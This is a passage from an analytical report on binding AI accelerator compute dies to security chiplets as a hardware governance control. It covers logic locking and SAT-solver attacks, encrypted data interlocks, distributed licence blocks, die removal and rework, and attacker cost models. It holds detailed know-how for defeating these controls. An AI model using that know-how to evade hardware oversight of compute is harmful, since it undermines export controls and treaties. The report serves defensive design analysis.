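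A designer might make leaked firmware useless by building the compute die to accept only firmware encrypted for that particular die. The leaked copy then fails unless the attacker makes the die accept unencrypted firmware. This removes the easy class break, but the protection again depends on a check that is vulnerable to fault injection.

Withheld data also shares a limit with the start-up check. Once the die has loaded the data, the attacker can disconnect the chiplet until the next restart. To prevent this, the die must keep needing something new from the chiplet.

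### Logic locking

Logic locking builds the dependency into the circuits. The designer adds logic gates that each take a key bit as an extra input, and with the wrong key the circuit runs but produces wrong results. The simplest schemes use XOR and XNOR gates, as in a small example in *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026). An XOR gate leaves a signal unchanged when its key bit is 0 and inverts it when the bit is 1, and an XNOR gate does the opposite. To bind the compute die to the security chiplet, the chiplet would send the key at each start-up, and the die would lose it when the power went off.

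A locked circuit never compares the key with anything, so it has no password-style check that a fault could force to pass. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) explains that part of the original purpose of locking was to stop a factory from making and selling extra chips, because the factory could not unlock them. A thief who takes compute dies before pairing could not unlock them either.

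An owner is better placed, because their accelerators already work. The best-known attack on logic locking, by Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, needs two things, according to *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026): a copy of the locked circuit design and one unlocked chip. The attacker uses a SAT solver, software that finds inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for an input on which two possible keys give different outputs. They try that input on the unlocked chip and discard every key that disagrees with it. If *F_L*(*x*, *K*) is the output of the locked design for input *x* and key *K*, and *F*(*x*) is the output of the unlocked chip, the keys left after *t* tests are

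{*K* : *F_L*(*x_i*, *K*) = *F*(*x_i*) for *i* = 1, …, *t*}

The attack ends when the circuit behaves identically under all the remaining keys. For example, a circuit might be meant to output 1 only when its inputs *a* and *b* are both 1. The designer puts an XOR gate on *a* and an XNOR gate on *b*, so the correct key is 0, 1.

| Key | What the circuit computes | Output when *a* = *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
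| 0, 1 | *a* AND *b* | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (NOT *a*) AND *b* | 0 |
| 0, 0 | *a* AND (NOT *b*) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (NOT *a*) AND (NOT *b*) | 0 |

The unlocked chip outputs 1, so a single test eliminates all three wrong keys. Real circuits need more tests, but often far fewer than the number of keys, so *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) argues that designers should report the time and number of tests an attack needs, not just the key length.

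Later schemes defend against the solver by making each wrong key fail on very few inputs. Each test then eliminates few keys, so the attack takes impractically long. But a wrong key that almost always gives the right answer may be good enough for an attacker. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) notes that an approximate key for such a scheme can have an error rate near zero in normal use. If a wrong key corrupts one input in 2^64, an accelerator performing 2 × 10^15 operations a second on random inputs would make one mistake about every two and a half hours.

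This defence suits AI especially poorly because neural networks tolerate errors. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that removing a quarter of the layers from the language model Llama2-13B only slightly reduced its performance. A lock on a compute die would therefore have to cause frequent and serious errors, and a solver can attack that kind of lock most easily.

Li and colleagues' own system locks a model instead of a chip. It uses 7,168 key bits to shuffle a few especially influential values in the model, with less than 0.1 per cent computational overhead, and only an accelerator with the right key can restore their order. Such an accelerator could still run any unlocked model, so the scheme does not bind the compute dies to the security chiplet. It also assumes that attackers cannot read the key from the hardware.

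The schemes that resist solvers have been vulnerable to other attacks. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) defeated 65 of 80 circuits locked with a leading method of the time by analyzing their structure. An attacker would first need the compute die's design, either stolen or reconstructed from the silicon. Reconstructing it would be a large one-time effort because an accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, but a state that takes part in manufacturing might already have the design. Such a state could also insert a hidden circuit that reveals the key. *TAAL* (2019) claims that this attack would defeat any locking method based on a stored key.

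An owner may not need any of this, because the chiplet sends the correct key to the compute die at every start-up, and the key then sits in registers where a probe might read it. The factory prints every die from the same masks, so they all share the same correct key, and reading it once would defeat the lock on every die (a class break). The designer could mix the key with a value unique to each die, so that each chiplet sends a different number. All the dies would still share the underlying key, but an attacker would also have to learn each die's own value.

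### An interlock on the data path

An accelerator cannot train a model without data, so the chiplet could control the data instead of the circuits. All the accelerator's data must pass through Petrie and Aarne's Interlock, which could be a block on the compute die, a chiplet beside it, part of the memory stack, or a separate relay or switch. If it were a chiplet, its design would depend little on how the compute die works, so it would be easier to use with different accelerators.

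The missing data changes constantly, so the attacker cannot record it once and replay it, and has to provide another path for it. If the compute die accepts unencrypted data, the attacker can replace the interposer with one that connects the die directly to the outside. This is far more work than holding one reset wire at a constant voltage, because the path consists of many high-speed connections. If the compute die accepts only data encrypted with a session key from its own chiplet, new wiring is not enough. But the circuit that enforces encryption is a gate, and a test mode that accepts unencrypted data would bypass it.

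Bandwidth is the main difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate what share of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic on each of its connections. They assume that AES-256 encryption takes about 50 operations per byte and that authentication adds 50%, for a total of 75. They then divide the operations needed per second by the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second.

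| Connection | Traffic per second | Calculation | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 3 terabytes | 3,000 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) | About 11 per cent |
| NVLink | 900 gigabytes | 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) | About 3 per cent |
| PCIe | 128 gigabytes | 128 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) | About 0.5 per cent |

The PCIe calculation in the table corrects a misprint in Petrie and Aarne's formula, which repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second and would give 11 per cent again. The correct bandwidth gives 0.48 per cent, which agrees with the 0.5 per cent they state.

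These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Even so, a chiplet between the compute die and its memory would have to receive and pass on 3 terabytes per second without adding much delay. It would be large and fast, unlike the small, slow processor that outsiders could easily audit. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *2.5D Root of Trust*, similarly expect security chiplets on a passive interposer to become the bottleneck for communication across the system, which is one reason they favour an active interposer. Their evidence comes from simulation, and they leave physical fault injection by malicious users out of scope.

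For binding, though, the interlock would only need to control NVLink and PCIe, not the memory, because blocking those two connections would cut the accelerator off from new data. Together they carry about 1,030 gigabytes per second, and encrypting that traffic would take about 4 per cent of the H100's computing power by the same method. If this is still too much for a small chiplet, it could authenticate a random sample of the traffic, which Petrie and Aarne suggest as a way to use much less computing power.

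The chiplet could also supply only the keys and leave encryption to circuits on the compute die. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for links between accelerators, each guarantee processor sends its session key only to approved partners, so a compute die without its chiplet could not read what the other accelerators sent. This keeps an unlocked accelerator out of a lawful cluster. It would not stop someone with 10,000 unlocked accelerators from connecting them to each other without encryption, unless the compute dies were built to require it.

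### Thousands of checks across the compute die

Most of the gates above have only a few critical points. Petrie's embedded off-switch, which Ansari calls the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch, spreads the gate over the whole die in thousands of security blocks. Each block works as follows.

1. The block generates a 128-bit nonce with its own random number generator.
2. An outside authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the chip returns it to the block.
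3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory has printed into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block increases its usage allowance.
4. The block performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as an addition or the routing of data, and subtracts one from the allowance each time.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that work.

Petrie estimates the size of a block from a published signature circuit with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, with some room for the rest of the block, each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks store no secrets for an attacker to extract. Nonces are also very unlikely to repeat. If every block in a million such chips received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would sign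 about 36 trillion licences, and the probability that a new nonce matched an old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

An attacker trying to unlock the chip by editing its circuits would have to make thousands of precise changes without damaging the essential logic next to them. Petrie notes that features on advanced chips are smaller than most common focused-ion-beam tools can resolve. A glitch attack would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits, and the designer could make each block check at a different random time.

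If each block independently failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 100 particular blocks failing together would be 1 in 10^200, so the main risk is a failure with a common cause. A flaw in the block's design would exist in all 10,000 copies, and a thief with the authoriser's private key could license every chip that accepts its signatures. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block. Some would replace random nonces with a counter, which would need about 2,000 antifuses for five years of daily licences. Others would use symmetric keys or post-quantum signatures.

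One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain 50 that the block selects at random. After five years an attacker might have seen half the secret, leaving about 25 unknown bits in a typical request. Petrie estimates that guessing them would take about a year at one guess per second. That estimate is too high, because some requests include fewer unknown bits. Averaged over all requests, a guess succeeds with probability (3/4)^50, so an attacker who made one guess at each new request would succeed in about 20 days at that rate.

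The blocks' position matters as much as their number. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 large processing units, and 10,000 blocks spread evenly among them would put about 52 in each. An attacker who defeated 52 blocks might then recover one unit. Placing blocks on paths that all the units share would make that one unit much less useful. Petrie recommends auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data. The design is still only a proposal, and he acknowledges that so many blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

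### What a separate chiplet still adds

Petrie's blocks use licences issued by an outside authoriser and do not need a security chiplet. Using them for binding would require the chiplet to issue the licences. But every compute die has the same public key printed into its blocks, so if every chiplet held the matching private key, an attacker who extracted it from one chiplet could unlock every accelerator.

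Each chiplet therefore needs its own key, and the blocks must know which one to accept. They could all read a single pairing record, but then an attacker could target the wires that carry it. Giving each of 10,000 blocks its own copy of a 256-bit record would take 2.56 million fuses. Alternatively, the authority whose key the blocks already have could sign a certificate linking the chiplet's key to the die's serial number. An attacker who falsified the serial number would still need a genuine chiplet or a key extracted from one. At 1 millisecond per signature, a chiplet would need 10 seconds to license all 10,000 blocks, so each allowance would have to last longer than that.

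In this design, the compute die does the enforcing and the chiplet decides when to permit work. The chiplet could receive one licence a month from a regulator and convert it into one-minute allowances, so the accelerator would not need a constant network connection. It could also keep time, meter usage and apply rules that the authorities update, while the blocks on the compute die stayed simple and fixed.

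But a dedicated processor on the compute die could do most of this too, and an attacker could not detach it. A separate chiplet would be easier to reuse in other makes of accelerator. Having a different manufacturer make the chiplet gives limited assurance to a government that distrusts the accelerator's maker, because the government must still trust that maker's compute die to obey the chiplet. An interlock chiplet partly avoids this problem by controlling the data from outside the compute die, as long as the owner cannot rebuild the package to bypass it.

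## How hard is it to take a die off an interposer or bridge and fit another?

Whether an owner can rebuild a package depends mainly on how the factory attached its dies. Technicians routinely replace whole packages on circuit boards, but replacing one die inside a finished package is much harder because its contacts are far smaller and hardened resin surrounds them. Engineers have proposed ways to do it, but a limited search found no published success rate for replacing a die on a finished interposer. Any estimate of the difficulty therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about assembly, failure analysis and repair.

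Which parts must survive removal depends on the attack. An attacker who only wants to get rid of the security chiplet can destroy it. To use the chiplet in another package, the attacker has to remove it intact, although pairing it with its compute dies would make even a perfect swap useless. An attacker who moves the compute dies to a new package can discard the old memory.

### Four kinds of attachment

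A grid of solder balls joins the package to the circuit board. TSMC, which makes chips and packages to other companies' designs, has built large test packages with balls 1 millimetre apart, according to Hou, Lee and colleagues in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*. Replacing a package is ordinary repair work, and *Rework*, the chip manufacturer Microchip's guidance for some of its small packages, explains how to replace a failed part. A swap attack depends on reusing the removed part, which *Rework* says technicians should not do in a final assembly.

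Some manufacturers also fill the gap between package and board with underfill, a resin that hardens around the solder and makes removal harder. SMT007 Magazine lists chemical softening, lasers and milling among the removal methods, and says manual removal typically needs a special "reworkable" underfill and highly trained operators.

Inside the package, the dies sit on microbumps, which are much smaller solder contacts. In TSMC's CoWoS packages, these are typically 30 to 60 micrometres apart, according to Hu, Liang and colleagues in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*. Underfill hardens around the microbumps, and a stiffer resin called moulding compound often surrounds the sides of the dies. *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* (Hunt, Bader and colleagues, 2021) explains that the compound lets the factory level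 the tops of dies of different heights so one heat spreader can cover them. It also steadies the joints near the dies' edges and keeps out moisture.

Packages with bridges also use microbumps. TSMC's CoWoS-L replaces the single large silicon interposer with a moulded one that contains small silicon bridges. Hu and colleagues' test package had more than ten bridges beneath three logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The factory makes this interposer first, attaches the dies, and then adds underfill and mould. Intel's EMIB embeds the bridges in the package substrate and needs no interposer. SemiAnalysis' *Packaging Developments from ECTC* gives 24 micrometres as the finest microbump spacing between TSMC's bridges and the dies above them.

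Products with these structures are already on sale. A cross-section of Apple's M1 Ultra processor, in conference slides from IEEE (2023), shows a silicon bridge with two separate underfills and moulding compound around it. Intel is also preparing its bridges for newer accelerator memory. According to SemiAnalysis, it presented simulations in 2026 of its EMIB-T version connected to HBM4E.

Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The factory polishes two pieces of silicon until they are extremely flat, then presses them together so that their copper contacts meet and the insulating material around the contacts bonds directly. Heating the pair, a step called annealing, makes the bond permanent. The bonded dies have no gap between them for underfill. *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*, a paper from Adeia, which sells the technology, says the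 contacts can be less than 1 micrometre apart.

If the contacts form a square grid with a spacing of *p* micrometres, each square millimetre has (1,000/*p*)² of them. The table uses this formula to compare the four attachments.

| Attachment | Spacing | Contacts per square millimetre | Bond | Surrounding resin | Can manufacturers rework it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package on a circuit board | About 1 millimetre | 1 | Solder balls | Sometimes underfill | Yes, routinely |
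| Dies on a silicon interposer | 30 to 60 micrometres | About 280 to 1,100 | Solder microbumps | Underfill, often with mould | Engineers have proposed methods, but no yield was found for finished interposers |
| Dies over embedded bridges | Down to 24 micrometres at TSMC | Up to about 1,700 | Solder microbumps | Underfill, often with mould | As for a silicon interposer |
| Hybrid bonding | Down to less than 1 micrometre | More than 1 million | Copper to copper, insulator to insulator | None between the dies | Before annealing, according to Adeia |

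### Heat, warpage and underfill

Hardened underfill holds a die in place even after the solder melts. Ordinary board assembly heats the entire package until its solder balls melt. Many microbumps use solder that melts at a similar temperature, but the underfill keeps them in place. Hou and colleagues put samples of their test packages through six heating cycles at 245 to 260 °C, then cut them open and found no defects at the points under most stress. This suggests that a few minutes of soldering heat need not ruin a package, though these were mechanical samples, so the test did not show whether memory and logic would still work.

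An attacker must break the resin's hold on one die while leaving it intact around the others. If the solder beneath a neighbouring die melts after its underfill has cracked, that die can shift or lose contacts. *Method of manufacturing a repairable multi-chip module*, an older patent, states that with one metal bonding method, the heat needed to remove a faulty die may damage others in the module. IBM engineers proposed heating a smaller area. *Method and Structure for Semiconductor Die Removal Rework*, a 2017 patent application by Ayotte, Richard and Sullivan, describes a localised induction heater for removing dies, including thin ones.

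Heat also warps the package, because silicon expands less than the organic substrate below it. Hou and colleagues measured this warpage in two test packages 91 millimetres across. In one, which had a metal lid, it rose from 65 micrometres at room temperature to about 150 at 240 °C. The other had more dies and a stiffening ring instead of a lid, and its warpage stayed within 200 micrometres at room temperature and 120 at 240 °C. An attacker who removes a lid to reach the dies therefore also changes how the package warps.

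Warpage causes less trouble for a small die than for a large one. If the lidded package bends evenly, with a total height difference of 150 micrometres across 91 millimetres, the difference under a die *d* millimetres wide is 150 × (*d*/91)² micrometres. For a compute die 26 millimetres wide, this is about 12 micrometres, a substantial part of a microbump's height. For a security chiplet 3 millimetres wide, it is less than 0.2 micrometres. The equipment would still have to allow for the slope of the surface, but warpage alone would rarely leave such a small chiplet with open contacts.

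A rebuilt accelerator could pass a short test and then fail during weeks of training. *Module Stress Correlation for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package* (Jung, Pham and colleagues, 2025) says that repeated heating and cooling intensely stresses packages with interposers, and that underfill between the interposer and the substrate commonly cracks. The cracks can break the solder joints there. *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging* (Lin and Landin), a white paper from the equipment maker Thermo Fisher, adds that voids in underfill can cause overheating and gradually degrade the connections.

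The neighbouring memory stacks are especially vulnerable because each contains many thin dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* notes that, in manufacturing, an unrecoverable defect in one die ruins the whole stack. If rework had, for example, an independent 2 per cent chance of damaging each of eight memory stacks and two compute dies, all ten would survive 82 per cent of the time. Precise local work could reduce the risk, but a mistake that bent or overheated the whole package could destroy several dies at once.

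### Removing the resin without ruining the dies

Failure analysts, who find out why chips have stopped working, often have to remove mould to reach a defect. Hunt and colleagues say that removing it from an interposer package without damaging the metal beneath is difficult but necessary. They used a microwave-generated plasma to etch the mould on a package with one large test die and four smaller ones. Other analysts have published pictures of the same kind of plasma removing mould from around an HBM stack and underfill from between the dies on an interposer. The plasma can also expose microbumps without attacking the metal or silicon.

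These results show that resin can be removed, but not that the accelerator would still work afterwards. Analysts need to preserve a fault long enough to study it, not return the package to service. The HBM demonstration includes pictures but no test of the memory after treatment. Analysts did test a much simpler product, a microSD card with stacked memory dies. They stored data on the card, removed the mould with plasma, and found the data intact. However, a memory card has far fewer connections than an accelerator, and they are larger. The analysts also did not remove a die and fit another.

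An attacker would also need to find out why an attempt failed. *EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis* explains that engineers cannot directly reach the connections between dies from the package substrate, so it is hard to tell where along a connection a fault lies. It describes a probing technique that can locate such faults with reasonable accuracy after a little preparation to expose the contacts. Specialists with this equipment could learn from their failures, but a repair shop might know only that the compute die and chiplet were not communicating.

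### How often would a replacement work?

Adeia reports the only yield figures found for replacing dies with very fine contacts. It describes two mechanical ways to lift a hybrid-bonded die soon after bonding, while the bond is still relatively weak. Replacement is possible for up to seven days at room temperature, or for a month or more at -20 °C. Adeia claims electrical yields of about 95 to 100 per cent after fitting new dies, similar to those for the original bonding. It gives no sample sizes, and it has a commercial interest in persuading manufacturers that they need not scrap an expensive hybrid-bonded assembly because of one bad die.

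Even if Adeia's figures are right, an attacker could use the rework window only inside the factory. Adeia says that after annealing the bond is permanent and nobody can separate the dies without damaging components. Manufacturers anneal the dies during normal production, so an accelerator's eventual owner would never receive a package still in the rework window. An insider could swap a die before annealing, but if the factory pairs the dies after assembly, this is equivalent to putting a different die in the package before the pairing is recorded.

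Besides the IBM application, the evidence on replacing dies on microbumps includes *System And Method For Multi-chip Module Die Extraction And Replacement* (Hughes, Ebel and colleagues, 2012). It describes a module from the defence company BAE Systems that is designed for die replacement, with an interposer made of separate sections joined by solder. A patent application shows that engineers thought a method worth protecting, but doesn't show how often it works. The BAE design also suggests that repairability is partly the package designer's choice, so a manufacturer that wanted to hinder swaps could leave such features out.

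Attaching new dies is difficult even without removing old ones. In *Assembly Challenges and Approaches for 2.5D Chiplet Based System*, Lim, Rotaru and colleagues at a Singapore government research institute joined up to eight chiplets through layers of fine wiring. Some chiplets had contacts 55 micrometres apart in one area and 130 micrometres apart elsewhere. Too much force during bonding squeezed the solder between the coarser contacts and short-circuited them. The team assembled dummy chiplets, measured the connections and corrected the process several times before they got good results, then successfully assembled working chips. An attacker would need similar practice and would also have to deal with used contacts and leftover resin.

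The number of contacts strongly affects the chance of success. If each of *N* contacts fails independently with probability *q*, all of them work with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. This example assumes contacts 40 micrometres apart and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, both chosen only for illustration.

| Die | Area | Contacts | Chance that all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chiplet | 4 square millimetres | 2,500 | 97.5 per cent |
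| Large compute die | 800 square millimetres | 500,000 | 0.7 per cent |

To fit the compute die with 95 per cent success, the attacker would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million contacts. The formula is too pessimistic for real dies, because many contacts carry power or ground in parallel and the die can tolerate losing a few. It also assumes that contacts fail independently, whereas warpage tends to open a whole group at one corner. But the comparison shows why fitting another security chiplet should be much easier than moving compute dies to a new package.

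### Repairing banned accelerators in China

Repair firms in China already service Nvidia accelerators that the United States bans from export to China. About a dozen firms offer the service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), which relies on two anonymous firms in Shenzhen. One had repaired gaming processors for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. It has a test room that holds 256 servers. The other firm said it could repair up to 200 chips a month.

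Together the two firms could therefore repair about 8,400 accelerators a year, close to Petrie's threshold of 10,000 for a serious attack. They mostly repair H100s and A100s. Their work includes replacing broken parts, fixing fans and circuit boards, and diagnosing and repairing memory faults.

BNN Bloomberg mentions memory repair without making clear what it involves, and does not report that anyone replaces dies inside a package. On a gaming card, the memory chips are separate packages that a technician can unsolder from the board. On an H100 or A100, the memory stacks sit beside the compute die on the interposer, so a technician might work around a fault in software or replace the entire package. Neither would require separating the dies.

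The repair trade is therefore strong evidence against relying on a security chip soldered to the board, but much weaker evidence against relying on a chiplet inside the package. Even a state that used packaging factories instead of repair shops would have to develop a process for taking finished packages apart, and we found no published result showing what proportion of accelerators would survive it.

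### Where the chiplet sits

A security chiplet is easiest to reach at the edge of the package, beside the compute dies. Once the lid is off, only resin holds it in place, and an attacker can work on it without lifting another die. This position also lets the manufacturer leave the compute dies where they are and cool them as before.

Putting the chiplet beneath a compute die protects it better, because an attacker has to disturb the valuable compute die to reach it. If microbumps join the two, the attacker must remove the compute die and later reconnect it. If the factory has hybrid-bonded and annealed them, prying them apart is likely to damage the compute die. An attacker could try to destroy the chiplet from below, but would then have to make new connections to extremely fine copper contacts. This arrangement is harder to build, since power and signals for the compute die must pass through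 or around the chiplet.

The manufacturer could also embed the chiplet in the interposer. Hu and colleagues' package shows that a factory can place small pieces of silicon in the mould beneath other dies, although theirs carry wiring and capacitors, not a security processor. To replace the interposer, an attacker would have to move three logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each had a 95 per cent chance of surviving removal and refitting, all eleven would survive 57 per cent of the time. The attacker could improve those odds by fitting new memory, but would still need someone to design and manufacture a substitute interposer.

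The last position is the base die, the bottom layer of a memory stack. It connects the memory dies above it to the rest of the package. Replacing the base die alone would mean taking the stack apart, but an attacker could replace the whole stack with an ordinary one, or disconnect it and use the others. If only one of eight stacks contained the security function, the accelerator would lose an eighth of its memory when that stack was disconnected. Binding the compute die to the stack that contains the security function would prevent both attacks.

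### Dies designed to break

A manufacturer could also design a die to break when removed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) explored this in SHIELD, a programme to detect counterfeit chips. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a tiny identification die too fragile to remove intact from its package. The die also has sensors that work without power and record attempts to unsolder the chip, take off its lid or image it.

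The research institute SRI International built a version 100 micrometres square and 30 micrometres thick. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) shows one embedded in the package of a reprogrammable chip. A handheld reader powers the die by radio and relays a challenge from a server. The whole check takes 1 to 2 seconds.

Draper, an engineering laboratory, worked on making the dies fragile. Freifeld and Chaparala, in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, describe etching a pattern into the back of the silicon beneath the circuit, so that removing the die should either shatter it or strain it enough to stop the circuit working. On a test wafer 10 micrometres thick, the pattern was 7 micrometres deep, leaving 3 micrometres of silicon where it was etched. But the die has to survive assembly and normal use. Freifeld and Chaparala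 also acknowledge that some of their patterns made the dies stronger.

Their heat sensor stores electric charge, which leaks away when the die gets hot. They measured the remaining voltage after up to five heatings, each about 90 seconds above 200 °C. A 700-rad dose of X-rays changed the voltage about as much as one heating, and a typical detailed X-ray scan delivers around 20,000 rads. A quarter of a millimetre of Kovar, a metal alloy used in package lids, would have blocked the X-rays in their test.

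In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, DARPA programme manager Serge Leef said the die would destroy itself or trigger its sensors if someone tried to remove it. He said it cost less than a cent and had reached technology readiness level 6 (a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions). DARPA was then looking for organisations to adopt it. Neither Leef's account nor the presentations from SRI and Draper give the number of dies that broke during attempted removals, so the programme demonstrated identification more clearly than resistance to removal.

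SHIELD also solves a different problem from binding. If the identification die breaks, an inspector can tell that something is wrong, but the chip it was attached to still works. Similarly, a fragile security chiplet would make it harder to harvest genuine chiplets from other packages, but it would not hinder an attacker who only wants to remove one. To protect against that attacker, the compute die would have to break. The compute die is much harder to make fragile, because an 800-square-millimetre die has 80,000 times the area of SRI's and must stay flat and strong while it gives off a lot of heat.

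A heat sensor on the compute die might be more practical. The die could read the sensor at start-up and stay idle if it had been through more soldering than assembly requires. But replacing a faulty package's solder balls or moving the package to a new board also heats the die, so a strict limit would disable some accelerators after lawful repairs. A looser limit would allow those repairs, but an attacker could then remove the security chiplet without exceeding it.

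## How much does binding add to the cost of an unlocked accelerator?

With the illustrative figures below, a short formula puts the added cost of binding at about $9,000 per unlocked accelerator if 95 per cent of attempts to replace a die succeed, and $39,000 if half do. These success rates are assumed, because nobody has published one for replacing a die in a finished package. An attack that works without opening the package could cost far less.

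### The cost of one working accelerator

Suppose an attacker spends *F* developing a method and uses it to unlock *N* accelerators. Each attempt costs *c* in labour, materials and machine time and succeeds with probability *y*, the yield. A failed attempt destroys an accelerator worth *V*.

On average, one success takes 1/*y* attempts, which cost *c*/*y*. All but one of those attempts fail, so there are 1/*y* − 1 failures per success, or (1 − *y*)/*y*. They destroy accelerators worth *V*(1 − *y*)/*y*. The attacker also spreads the development cost over *N* accelerators, so the expected cost of each working unlocked accelerator is

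*F*/*N* + *c*/*y* + *V*(1 − *y*)/*y*

The table assumes that *F* = $50 million, *N* = 10,000, *c* = $2,000 and *V* = $30,000. None of these values was measured. The value of *N* matches the number of chips in Petrie's security goal. The value of *c* is within the range that repair firms in Shenzhen charge to repair an AI chip, although there is no evidence that their repairs include replacing dies.

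| Yield | Development | Attempts | Lost accelerators | Total added cost | Accelerators needed to unlock 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | $5,000 | $2,105 | $1,579 | $8,684 | 10,526 |
| 80 per cent | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $15,000 | 12,500 |
| 50 per cent | $5,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $39,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 per cent | $5,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 | $135,000 | 50,000 |

These totals exclude the price of the unlocked accelerator itself, because the attacker would have to pay that even without binding. Including it gives *F*/*N* + (*c* + *V*)/*y*, or about $38,700, $45,000 and $69,000 for the first three rows. Petrie's example of a clandestine $1 billion project could therefore tolerate a low yield. After $50 million of development, the remaining $950 million would pay for about 29,700 attempts at $32,000 each, enough to unlock 10,000 accelerators at a yield of 34 per cent.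 However, obtaining 29,700 accelerators might be harder than paying for them.

*V* is the value that a failure destroys, which may be less than the purchase price. If a failed attempt ruins the memory but leaves the compute dies intact, the attacker can reuse the dies. If it leaves the accelerator locked but undamaged, the attacker loses only *c* and can try again. Accelerators destroyed while developing the method count toward *F*, and 500 of them would account for $15 million of the assumed $50 million.

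If an owner's accelerators are already locked and it cannot use or sell them, it loses almost nothing when an attempt to unlock one fails. A state could be in this position if it left a treaty and the authorities stopped issuing licences for its accelerators. At a yield of 50 per cent, setting *V* = 0 reduces the added cost from $39,000 to $9,000. The state's main loss is capacity, because it can recover only half of its accelerators.

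### When yield matters most, and when it stops mattering

Lost accelerators make up more than half of the added cost when

*y* < (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *F*/*N*)

With the assumed figures, this threshold is 28,000/35,000, or 80 per cent. At that yield, halving the cost of each attempt would save the attacker $1,250 per unlocked accelerator, while raising the yield to 90 per cent would save about $4,400.

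A low yield also gives the attacker a reason to invest in a better method. Raising the yield from 50 to 80 per cent would save $24,000 per accelerator, or $240 million over 10,000 of them. The attacker could spend almost that much on further development and still save money. A design that relies on difficult rework may therefore protect the first few hundred accelerators much better than the ten-thousandth.

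Development costs make up most of the cost per accelerator when the attacker has few of them, since the same $50 million spread over 100 accelerators adds $500,000 to each. A manufacturer can make attackers pay this cost more often by changing the binding design between generations, as long as the old method doesn't work on the new design.

A class break can remove the other two terms. If an attacker finds a flaw in the start-up program that they can exploit from outside the package, *c* is close to zero and *y* is close to 1, so only *F*/*N* remains. If *F* is $50 million, that is $5,000 per accelerator for 10,000 accelerators and about $110 for 450,000, the number of advanced AI chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 and 2025. *F* could also be much lower if an employee sells the necessary secret.

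Some shared secrets lower the cost of the attack more than others. Without pairing, a key extracted from one chiplet works for every accelerator, but the attacker still has to open each package and connect an imitation chiplet, so *c* and the risk of damage remain. A stolen debug password that works through an external port removes the need for this physical work.

### Buying an accelerator another way

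A rational attacker would compare the cost of unlocking with the price of getting the same computing power elsewhere. Let *P* be the price of an equally capable accelerator without binding. Buying a bound accelerator and unlocking it is cheaper only if

*y* > (*c* + *V*)/(*P* − *F*/*N*)

If an unbound accelerator costs $40,000, the yield must exceed 91 per cent, but at $60,000 it only needs to exceed 58 per cent. These prices are also assumptions. A comparison with real prices should include smugglers' mark-ups, the risk of losing a shipment, and differences in speed and electricity use. For example, an unbound accelerator with half the speed at two-thirds of the price costs more for the same amount of computation.

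Attackers have other options besides smuggling. Petrie and Aarne write that Chinese AI companies use weaker accelerators that comply with export controls, and probably also rented cloud computing and smuggled chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which had about half the NVLink bandwidth of the H100s it could not buy. A company with similar options might find unlocking unattractive even at a good yield.

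Petrie and Aarne consider a mechanism secure enough if, for most actors in most circumstances, defeating it costs more than it is worth. By this standard, binding does not have to withstand every attack. But it can meet the standard without making governance effective if attackers have a cheaper way to get unrestricted computing power. Binding matters more as unbound accelerators become scarce or obsolete, which Petrie and Aarne expect to take years after a new design goes on sale.

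### How smart-card evaluators rate attacks

Smart-card evaluators compare physical attacks by giving them points. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the method for the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme. This text is a draft of version 2. ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, since updated) lists a final version, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one.

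Evaluators score two phases of an attack and add the results. Identification means developing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another device, and ENISA assumes a different attacker does this using instructions from the first phase. The table gives the range of points for each factor in the draft.

| Factor | Range | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
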